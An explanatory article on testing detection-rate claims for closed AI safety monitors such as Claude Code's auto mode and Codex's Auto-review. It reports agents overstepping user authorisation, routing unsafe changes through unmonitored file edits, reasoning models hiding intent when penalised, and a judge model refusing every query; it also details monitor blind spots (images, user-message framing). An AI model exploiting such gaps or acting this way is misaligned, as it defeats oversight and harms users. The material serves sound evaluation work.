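# How outsiders can verify performance claims about closed-source AI safety monitors

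## What safety monitors are and why outsiders cannot simply inspect them

A safety monitor is software that judges an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags or blocks those it deems unsafe. Vendors also call these products guardrails or safety classifiers, and many are themselves AI models. They matter more as AI systems move from answering questions to carrying out long tasks with little supervision. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) writes that the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on monitoring during use, along with audits before release and investigations after incidents. A monitor's provider, the company that makes or runs it, often publishes a figure for how well it works. Buyers, regulators and researchers then have to decide how much to trust that figure, usually without seeing how the monitor reaches its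 decisions.

In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, a monitor for its coding agent Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, a walled-off area of the computer where it can do only limited damage, and it must ask permission before doing anything outside it, such as contacting an unfamiliar website. Auto-review approves or denies those requests in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reported that the monitor denied 90.3% of a set of artificial cases in which an overeager agent tried to send data where it should not go, weaken security or do something irreversible.

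A company might rely on the 90.3% figure to decide whether to let Codex work on its systems. Once the monitor is running, the company can watch it approve and deny requests, but can learn very little about that figure this way. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied 7. The tally would be the same if five of the 713 had been dangerous. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor offers no guarantee. When they tried to break it, they found cases where an agent could mislead it into approving a command.

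### The main kinds of monitor

The most familiar monitors are filters that label prompts and replies. The label determines whether the system complies or refuses, as *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) describes. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) gives the examples of OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard, which sort text into fixed categories such as self-harm and hate speech. They can therefore miss a harm that fits no category or appears in a language the training data barely covers. Microsoft's Prompt Shields looks for attacks hidden in text. For the user's prompt and each attached document, it returns a field called "attackDetected" that is either true or false. The model behind a label may be large or small. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* introduces LeanGuard, a classifier that performed about as well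 as much bigger monitors that write out their reasoning first, at roughly a hundredth of the running cost. A customer who receives only the label has little way of telling which kind of monitor produced it.

A gate on an agent's actions has a harder job, because whether deleting a folder is dangerous depends on what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate for the company's coding agent that receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own commentary so that it cannot influence the gate's decision, and the results of earlier commands because a hostile web page could plant instructions there. A quick first pass answers yes or no and leans towards blocking, and whatever it flags goes to a slower pass that reasons before it decides. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, OpenAI's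 reviewer does receive tool results and the agent's visible updates, though not its hidden reasoning, and it returns a rationale with each decision. Neither gate checks every action. Auto-review does not receive actions that stay within the sandbox, and Claude Code allows file edits inside the user's project without a check. A detection rate measured at the gate therefore leaves out any harm those actions cause.

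Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor can read that too. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), one language model read another's reasoning and flagged cases where it subverted coding tests, deceived users or gave up on hard problems. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But when OpenAI penalised a model for its "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued and the model hid its intent. IT Brief Australia reported that the monitor OpenAI runs on its own staff's coding agents reads the whole conversation, including reasoning and tool results. Monitors of this kind will be the hardest for outsiders to test, because a tester needs the raw reasoning as well as the monitor, and the provider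 may share neither.

### The basic error rates

All of these monitors can wrongly flag safe actions or miss unsafe ones. Suppose a monitor judges 1,000 actions, of which 100 are actually unsafe.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Truly harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The *detection rate* is the share of unsafe cases that the monitor flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The *miss rate* is the remaining 10%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. (Technical papers call the detection rate recall, and call misses and false alarms false negatives and false positives.) *Prevalence* is the share of traffic that is unsafe, here 10%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are truly unsafe, here 90 out of 135, or two thirds. Precision falls steeply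 when unsafe cases are rare, even if the miss rate and false alarm rate stay the same.

Many monitors compute a score and flag a case when the score passes a *threshold*. With a higher threshold, the monitor in the table might flag 80 of the unsafe actions and only 9 of the harmless ones, which would raise precision to about 90% but double the miss rate, even though the monitor itself is no better or worse. A detection rate therefore means almost nothing without the false alarm rate at the same threshold (a monitor that blocks everything detects 100%). The second of Anthropic's two passes makes the same tradeoff, cutting false alarms on real traffic from 8.5% to 0.4% but raising misses on real overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. A tester needs the scores to work out both rates at every threshold, because yes-or-no answers give the rates only at the threshold in use.

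### What providers keep closed, and why

"Closed-source" can mean that a provider withholds one or more parts of a monitor. These parts are the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model; the written instructions that tell a general-purpose model how to judge; the training data; the threshold; and the routing rules, which determine which version of the monitor handles which request and which requests skip it. Few monitors are closed in every respect. OpenAI publishes Auto-review's code and written policy, and lets business customers replace part of the policy, but the GPT-5.4 model that originally applied it is proprietary.

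A monitor's performance depends on its threshold and routing as well as its weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists changes that look modest but can materially raise the risk of misuse or failure, including relaxing a filter threshold, swapping a safety classifier, and altering routing for some users or at some hours of the day. A test result therefore applies only to the *configuration* tested, which is the exact monitor version, instructions, threshold, routing and surrounding system.

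Providers have good commercial and security reasons for secrecy. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that an evaluator who works for several companies can unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and that even the probabilities a model attaches to its output can reveal its size and architecture. The security argument is stronger for monitors than for most software, because someone who has the rules and the threshold can test attacks in private until one gets through. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the code that the social network X made public, accepts that full disclosure of moderation rules or safety thresholds would let coordinated groups evade them, even though secrecy hindered the study.

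The strength of that argument depends on whom the monitor is guarding against. People trying to get weapons advice past a filter will study any rules published about it. Much of Auto-review's work is catching an agent's own mistakes, and publishing the rules doesn't help anyone cheat in those cases. That may be part of why OpenAI could publish them.

Secrecy limits what outsiders can check. *A Code-Level Audit of X* lists dead-ends, points where the public code calls a model or a set of weights that X did not release, and concludes that together they prevent outsiders from scrutinising the most consequential decisions. Releasing more code would not fully solve this, because where a language model makes the judgement, outsiders cannot reconstruct its outputs from the code around it.

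### What queries alone can establish

A tester with *black-box* access can only send inputs and observe outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits need more than this. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, liken it to doing biology without a microscope. Charnock and colleagues object more specifically that queries cannot efficiently cover the vast space of possible inputs, so the result depends on what the tester thinks to try. They add that black-box methods have a poor record of finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. For example, if a monitor approved anything containing a particular phrase, tests without that phrase would not reveal the flaw.

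Queries also reveal little about why a monitor fails. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how many of a system's refusals are due to its guardrail, tested two text-only monitors that the researchers ran themselves. They knew their set-up dropped images before calling either monitor, so they could explain why an image wasn't blocked. The study declines to draw the same conclusion about a commercial monitor that its user cannot inspect, because the monitor's answer is the same whether it never received an input or received it and ignored it.

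*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit, with the advantage that the evidence comes from the system as it behaves in practice. The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, partly because they have different claims in mind. Much of the critics' case concerns dangerous abilities that a model might conceal, whereas a detection rate is a claim about behaviour, which queries can measure. Enough well-chosen test cases can establish whether a monitor flags 90% of a defined type of action, provided that the provider runs the same monitor for the tester as for everyone else. Such tests are far weaker evidence that no determined attacker will evade the monitor.

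### Who is asking, and what access they start with

A buyer wants to know how well the monitor will perform on its own traffic, under its own settings, and how many false alarms its staff will have to handle. It starts with the provider's documentation and the monitor's answers. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) point out in *CorrectGuard* that commercial monitors often return a decision with no score, and that privacy terms can forbid anyone from reading the live inputs, so the operator knows what the monitor decided but has no direct way to learn whether it was right. Public benchmarks are an uncertain guide. Faulkner and colleagues ran three openly available monitors on 13 public datasets and found average miss rates of 46% to 59%, though some of those datasets contain attacks that a general content filter may not have been built to catch.

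Regulators want to know whether a provider's claims are true and whether it is meeting its legal duties, and some can compel it to give them access. Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate general-purpose AI models and request access to them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says this can include source code, weights and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also make the provider switch off logging that would track its tests. Outside experts appointed by the Commission must keep business secrets, which answers the trade-secret objection while still giving them the information they need. However, the power concerns general-purpose models and does not clearly cover a small filter sold on its own. American regulators have weaker powers. Six large companies have agreed with the White House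 to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish.

Researchers want to learn whether a method works in general and where it fails, and they want to publish what they find. Most start with the same access as an ordinary customer. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators of leading AI systems get only public access, while a select few get early or privileged access.

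Charnock and colleagues describe an evaluator's access in three strands: how deeply the evaluator can get into the model, what inside information the company shares, and how much time the evaluator has. They combine these into three levels of access, which they designed for testing models for dangerous abilities, but each level also covers the monitors around the model.

| Level | Access to the monitor | Information about the monitor | Time |
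|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Switch it on and off | Performance figures, architecture, refusal logic | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | See its response to each input and output | As AL1 | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 (white-box) | Inspect and test it separately from the model | Thresholds and safety datasets, including adversarial prompts | More than 20 business days |

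Even AL1 gives testers more than they usually get today. A tester who can switch the monitor off can separate its blocks from the model's own refusals, which an ordinary customer can't do. Testers also often get less time than AL1 allows. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had less than a week. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further with British and American government institutes, sharing classifier scores, details of safeguard architecture and known vulnerabilities. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. More of one strand of access does not make up for too little of another, since a tester with five days will not get through a thick file of documentation.

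Brundage and colleagues instead grade how much confidence a finished audit deserves. Their four AI Assurance Levels range from a few weeks' work on one system, mainly through black-box queries, to continuous verification that could expose a company trying to deceive its auditor. They judged the upper two levels not yet feasible. The lower two can catch honest errors but are less likely to catch fraud, so for now anyone who uses such an audit still relies partly on the provider's good faith.

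Outsiders can still check claims about a monitor they cannot inspect. An independent laboratory or auditor can run its own cases through the monitor and report the error rates. A neutral party can hold a secret test set in escrow so that the provider cannot tune the monitor to it before the test. Testers can plant canaries, which are cases where they already know how the deployed monitor responds, to catch a provider that alters its answers under test. Sealed hardware and cryptographic proofs can show that a particular program produced a particular result without revealing the program's secrets. A red team, people with permission to attack the monitor, can look for inputs that ordinary test sets would miss.

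## What a published detection rate leaves unsaid

A detection rate means little unless the provider also states which cases it used, who labelled them, which configuration it ran, where it set the threshold, and whether the refusals came from the monitor or the model behind it. For example, several groups measured auto mode, the gate on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, between March and November 2026 and found miss rates from 5.7% to 81%, which can all be correct. Many people now depend on this monitor, since the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

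### Which cases

Anthropic's first figures, published in March, came from three separate sets of cases. The monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls (the commands and other operations an agent carries out) from employees' sessions. It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

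The 52 overeager actions are the most realistic of the unsafe cases, but 17% of 52 is only nine actions, which leaves the true rate very uncertain. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions where an employee refused the action or it was flagged later, so the set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the monitor's first pass on the same set, so the result may be somewhat better than it would be on new cases.

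In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), a group from Hong Kong and Zurich, built a much harder test. They wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to delete code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. A typical request is "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", in an environment that also contains similar jobs the agent must leave alone. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe.

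| | Unsafe actions | Missed | Harmless actions | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the monitor | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| Not reviewed (file edits) | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The overall miss rate (81.0%) is higher than the rate for reviewed actions (70.3%) because auto mode doesn't check edits to files inside the user's project. When the agent couldn't find the usual command-line tool, it edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects instead, and 51 unsafe edits went through this way. A user would experience the overall rate on these tasks. The rate for reviewed actions reflects the monitor's judgement, which was close to useless here, since it blocked 30% of the unsafe actions it reviewed and 32% of the harmless ones. The gap depends partly on the test environment, because more actions would probably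 have gone through the monitor if the tools had worked. Anthropic exempts project edits because users can review them through version control, but Ji and colleagues point out that this helps less when the files control live operations.

None of this contradicts Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's cases came from everyday work in which an agent occasionally overstepped, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately placed forbidden targets next to permitted ones. They warn readers not to compare the two rates directly. Anthropic's own misses also help explain the gap. In most of those it examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The stress test consists almost entirely of questions about permission, so a monitor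 with that weakness should do much worse on it.

In August Anthropic compared auto mode with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom met one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. However, they were working in a made-up environment with nothing of their own at stake, which may have made them more careless than they would be at work.

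The August result implies a miss rate of 11%, which may be lower than 17% simply because the test was easier, since Anthropic chose these commands to be clearly dangerous. (On attacks that Apollo Research designed to get past the monitor, a strengthened version missed 7%.) Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for the study.

### Who labelled them

Somebody has to decide which actions were unsafe before anyone can count misses. Ji and colleagues wrote a fixed list of permitted targets for each request, then had an AI model, Claude Opus, judge each action against the list. A person independently checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would change the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points, so labelling errors don't explain the result.

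It is harder to say whether the lists themselves were fair. In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 tasks on OpenAI's Codex, Qwen Code and a newer version of Claude Code. Auto mode missed 13 of 24 unsafe actions (54%). The researchers found that 132 of the 143 unsafe actions across the three products were unsafe because of a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the list allowed deleting only the user's own.

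Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and submitted the same actions again. Auto mode's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and its false alarm rate from 42% to 2%. The conditions were ideal, because the added rules were the ones that defined the labels, and real users rarely spell out so much. Still, the results suggest that much of the apparent poor judgement in the stress test was due to missing information.

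That does not fully excuse the monitor's performance, though. Anthropic's written policy treats anything an agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one of its examples, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the closest name. Anthropic says auto mode should block this because the job could belong to someone else. Under this policy the monitor should block a guessed target even when the guess is right, so some of the stress test's "harmless" actions would count as unsafe and some of its false alarms would count as correct blocks.

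Anthropic's August article also compares real sessions, which an AI model labeled. The article reports serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Anthropic drew both groups from sessions that its safety systems had flagged, so the comparison leaves out any harm those systems missed. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

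### Which configuration and which threshold

The fall in the miss rate from 70.3% in April to 54% in November is weak evidence of progress, because the November test used a newer monitor and a different agent, which proposed different actions. The November test also had only 24 unsafe cases, and when Yang and colleagues ran the monitor on those same 24 actions three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

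A product's name doesn't reliably indicate how it was configured for a test. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares approval systems for coding agents and includes an entry called "Claude Code Auto Mode", but the researchers had set the judging model to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The entry therefore shows how a competitor's model applied Anthropic's rules and instructions.

How a tester delivers the cases can matter just as much. Anthropic hasn't released auto mode's source code, so *Ajar* (2026), a benchmark of defences for agents, had to test auto mode inside Claude Code by telling the agent which call to propose. Auto mode allowed some calls and denied others when that instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before a conversation. But it allowed every call when the instruction was in the user's message, presumably because the user then seemed to have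 asked for the call. The agent also never issued some of the calls, so auto mode had fewer scored cases than the other defences.

Auto mode's two passes show how much the threshold can change a published detection rate. On Anthropic's artificial data leaks, the first pass alone missed 1.8% and the two passes together missed 5.7%, so a provider could truthfully advertise a detection rate of either 98.2% or 94.3%.

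Codex shows the same effect less obviously. Its monitor, Auto-review, approved 78 of 84 unsafe actions (93%) in the November test, although OpenAI had reported that it denied 90.3% of a different, artificial set. Auto-review rates both how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. When given the missing rules, it rated 76 of the 84 actions as poorly authorised. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. A stricter cut-off would have blocked those 16 as well, though it is unknown how many false alarms it would have added.

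### Who did the refusing

Yang and colleagues also replaced auto mode's judging model with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5, and misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. The drop came from refusals, not better judgement. The new model refused to answer any of the 197 questions that reached the second pass, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On 224 authorised actions from another set of tasks, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

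Refusals come more often from the model that the monitor is supposed to protect than from the monitor itself. *0%, 45%, or 99%* counts the two kinds of refusal separately. When a monitor blocks a request, the system returns a fixed message and the model never receives the request, so no refusal can come from both. The researchers counted the monitor's blocks by searching for that exact message, then used an AI judge to find the model's own refusals among the remaining replies. The monitor's share is its blocks divided by all refusals.

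They applied this to WildGuard, a monitor that reads only text, with 100 harmful requests in each test.

| What the monitor received | Monitor's blocks | Model's refusals | Monitor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text, with the request in an image | 0 | All of them | 0% |
| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

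The monitor could not achieve the 99% in real use, because the tester gave it the plain request that the attacker was hiding. Testing this way makes the monitor look much more effective than it is. It cut successful attacks by 38 to 59 percentage points when given the plain request, but by only 9 to 20 points when given what an attacker would actually send.

WildGuard blocked all 100 undisguised harmful requests when they were presented as text, and Llama Guard blocked 81. When the researchers turned the same words into images, both of these text-only monitors blocked none, while a monitor that could read images blocked 99 in either format. The text-only monitors also blocked none of 200 harmless requests in image form. Because they gave the same answer for all 300 images, their answers provided no information about which requests were harmful, and their score of zero needs a different explanation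 from an ordinary low score.

A monitor that never receives an input has a gap in coverage, which a different threshold or better training would not fix. Those changes might improve a monitor with a low score, which still separates some unsafe cases from harmless ones. A monitor that never receives the input would also have a false alarm rate of 0%, which would look perfect. Auto mode has this kind of gap, since it allowed all 93 file edits in the stress test, both safe and unsafe.

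A capable model can hide such a gap by refusing requests that the monitor misses. When the requests were in images, one model refused 100 out of 100 with the image-reading monitor and 91 with a text-only one. The image-reading monitor produced 99 of those 100 refusals, but the text-only monitor produced none of the 91. With a more compliant model, attacks succeeded 60% of the time with no monitor, 59% and 61% with the two text-only monitors, and 2% with the image-reading one. A buyer might therefore not discover the gap until after switching to a more compliant model.

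The share of requests that a monitor blocks doesn't show how much the monitor adds, because the model might have refused many of them anyway. To measure that, a tester has to run the same cases with the monitor switched off. Anthropic published a comparison of this kind in August. It had hired Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks, ten times each, that placed hostile instructions in material the agent would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol running Auto-review.

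Those two figures are weak evidence that auto mode is the better monitor, because they mostly reflect how well the models themselves resist attack. Without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so it had almost nothing left to stop. In Codex's Full Access mode, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, and switching to Auto-review mode cut that rate by more than two thirds.

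### When a provider must have evidence

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Workado for advertising its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The claim took the same form as a published detection rate for a safety monitor. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built the model behind the tool nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

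Workado took its 98.3% from the students' tests on academic writing, but its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday text. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written samples.

The 53.2% is a detection rate, but the FTC announced it as an accuracy rate, and one of its directors said the product did "no better than a coin toss". A coin toss would also flag half of all human writing, while the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of it, if both of the students' figures come from one evenly split test. Workado's claim was still far too high for its customers' text, but the FTC had also quoted a detection rate without the false alarm rate. Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

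The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time. That means tests or other research that qualified people have carried out objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. Workado must have timely evidence each time it repeats a claim. A monitor provider under the same terms could hardly keep citing results from before it changed its monitor.

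The order binds only Workado, but it applies a much older rule. In a policy statement, the FTC (1984) said that advertisers must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. A company that lacks this basis breaks the law even if later tests prove the claim true, although the FTC may then decide not to pursue the case. How much evidence a company needs depends on, among other things, the consequences of a false claim, the cost of gathering evidence and what experts consider reasonable. A false claim about a safety monitor could have serious consequences, which is an argument for demanding more evidence.

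The rule requires a company to have evidence for its claims, but not to show it to customers. The draft order would have made Workado post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). The final order does not include this requirement. Two advocacy groups also asked the FTC to require independent testing, but it declined.

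### A template for a testable claim

The order does include a useful list of the records Workado must keep. They cover the test method, the data and its sources, the mix of cases, the steps taken to separate training and test data, why the data suits the expected use, and the raw counts. Yang and colleagues would add the labelling rule, the limits stated in each request, and the information available to the monitor.

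The template below combines these with the points above. It compares Anthropic's March claim with the November test of Claude Code. A tester would have to ask about the gaps in Anthropic's column before trying to repeat the result.

| What to state | Anthropic, March 2026 | Yang and colleagues, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor and version | Auto mode, judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6; Claude Code version not given | Auto mode in Claude Code 2.1.311, judged by Claude Sonnet 5 |
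| What the monitor sees | User's messages and the agent's tool calls | User's messages and the agent's tool calls |
| Unsafe cases | 52 overeager actions from employees' sessions | 24 actions on forbidden targets, from 128 ambiguous tasks |
| Harmless cases | 10,000 tool calls from employees' sessions; share that skips the monitor not given | 52 actions on permitted targets, from the same tasks |
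| Source of the labels | An employee's refusal or a later flag | Fixed lists of permitted targets |
| Threshold | Both passes, default rules | Product's own setting; no answer counts as a block |
| Misses | 17% | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| False alarms | 0.4% | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Source of the refusals | Monitor only, on actions the agent had already proposed | Monitor only, on actions the agent had already proposed |
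| Separation from tuning | None for the first pass, which Anthropic tuned on the overeager set | Uncertain, as the tasks had been public since April |
| Can others repeat it? | Not without the cases, which Anthropic did not publish with the results | Yes, with public tasks and code |

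## How to measure a detection rate and how sure the result is

A tester who knows which cases, labels and configuration a claim rests on can rerun the test and count the misses. The count still depends partly on luck. If Anthropic had collected a different 52 overeager actions, auto mode might have missed six, or thirteen, with no change in the monitor. A confidence interval shows how much this luck could have changed the result. If many testers each drew fresh cases and calculated a 95% interval, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate.

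### The interval around a measured rate

The interval most people learn first is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a measured rate p in n cases. For nine misses in 52 cases, the interval is 7.0% to 27.6%. The formula relies on a bell-curve approximation that works well only for large samples. If a monitor misses nothing, p and the standard error are both zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point and implies that the monitor is perfect, even if it was tested on only ten cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small tests and found that even with 100 cases these "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

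They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the one that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. Wilson kept every candidate for the true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, and he computed the standard error from the candidate instead of from the measurement. Solving for the two end points gives:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96. For auto mode, p is 9/52, or 0.173, and z²/n is 0.074. The middle of the interval is (0.173 + 0.037) ÷ 1.074 = 0.196, and the margin on either side is 0.102. The true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%, which means a detection rate between 70% and 91%. Yang and colleagues' 13 misses in 24 give a wider range for the miss rate, from 35% to 72%. Anthropic's 1,000 artificial data leaks give a much narrower one, from 4.4% to 7.3%, but for an easier kind of case.

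The interval accounts only for random variation in which cases were drawn from one source. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a clean result on one kind of case does not limit how high the failure rate could be on another kind, unless the tester has some reason to link the two. Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, also compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those queries were ordinary traffic, so the benchmarks may still be close to what real attackers send, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

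### How many cases a claim needs

A tester planning a test can calculate the number of cases needed from the provider's claim. Suppose a provider claims 99% detection, and the tester wants a test that a worse monitor would pass no more than 5% of the time. A monitor that misses 1% of unsafe cases catches n independent cases in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ. That probability falls to 5% when n is ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1, so the tester needs 299 unsafe cases, and the monitor must catch them all. For a claim of 99.9% detection, the same calculation gives 2,995 cases.

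If a monitor catches all n test cases, the result supports a miss rate of at most roughly 3/n. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies this rule to a failure rate of one in a billion, which would take about three billion runs without a failure to support.

Allowing one miss means adding the probability of exactly one miss, so the condition becomes 0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05. The smallest n that satisfies it is 473.

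| Claimed detection rate | Cases needed with no miss | With one miss allowed | With two misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The longer tests are less likely to fail good monitors. A monitor that really detects 99.9% of unsafe cases would fail the 299-case test about a quarter of the time, because that test allows no misses. It would pass the 473-case test 92% of the time. Monitors only slightly better than their claim need much longer tests. *CORE-RL* (2026), which covers reliability tests for AI-controlled simulated robots, calculates that showing with 90% confidence that a system fails less than 5% of the time takes 45 runs with no failures, 306 runs with ten, or 1,202 runs with fifty. A system that fails about 4% of the time can therefore meet this standard, but only after more than a thousand runs.

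The tester has to choose a row and column before starting. A tester might plan for 299 cases with no misses, see one miss, and then continue to 473 cases in the hope of passing under the one-miss rule. Under this procedure, a monitor with exactly 99% detection would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and further extensions would raise that rate. Testers who want to look at the results as they arrive can use anytime-valid bounds, which stay correct whenever the test stops. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, these bounds raise the number of cases needed by only a small multiple.

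Comparing two monitors takes more cases than checking one. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,679 cases per monitor to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% failure rate and a 0.5% one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends running both monitors on the same cases, which helps because some cases are hard for both and that shared difficulty cancels out. Only the cases where the monitors disagree then affect the comparison. If one monitor catches 12 cases that the other misses, and the other catches 4 that the first misses, the first is not clearly better, because two equally good monitors would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

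None of this is possible if the provider publishes only a percentage. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures from leading AI developers and found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both the failures and the total.

### Near-copies do not count as separate cases

These sample sizes assume independent cases, where the result on one case doesn't help predict the result on another. Cases in real test sets often aren't independent, because rewording an old attack is faster than inventing a new one. A tester might write 10 dangerous prompts and have a language model produce 30 versions of each. A monitor that catches one version will probably catch most of the other 29, so the 300 results contain far less information than results from 300 separate prompts would.

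Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if versions of the same prompt behave no more alike than versions of different prompts, and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. With m versions of each prompt, n cases are worth roughly n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 cases are worth 300 ÷ 15.5, or about 19. A clean run on 19 independent cases supports a detection rate of only about 85%, whereas 300 would have supported 99%. (Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into formulas for independent cases is only a rough guide, and prefers a statistical model with the groups built in.)

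More rewordings of the same prompts hardly help, because with 10 prompts the effective number can't exceed 10 ÷ ρ, which is 20 here. Adding an eleventh prompt with its own 30 versions would raise the effective number to 21.

The correlation may be higher than 0.5. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about industrial maintenance, builds about 45 questions from each of its rules. The correlation within a rule was near 0.9, so the full set was equivalent to only about 130 independent questions. Treating all the questions as independent gave a margin of error of 1.2 percentage points, but the true margin was 7.5. Miller found a milder effect in a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where the true standard error was three times the naive one.

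Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for the correlation between results in the same group. It works well when there are many groups, but a tester with 10 prompt families has too few. In simulations with few cases, Bowyer and colleagues found that it still produced intervals that were too narrow, and that only a Bayesian model of the groups gave the right coverage.

Running the same case several times raises a similar problem. Auto mode's misses on one set of 24 actions varied from 10 to 16 between runs. Repeats help average out this inconsistency, but they don't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of those 24 actions. In Miller's worked example, answering each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of repeats could cut it by more than two thirds.

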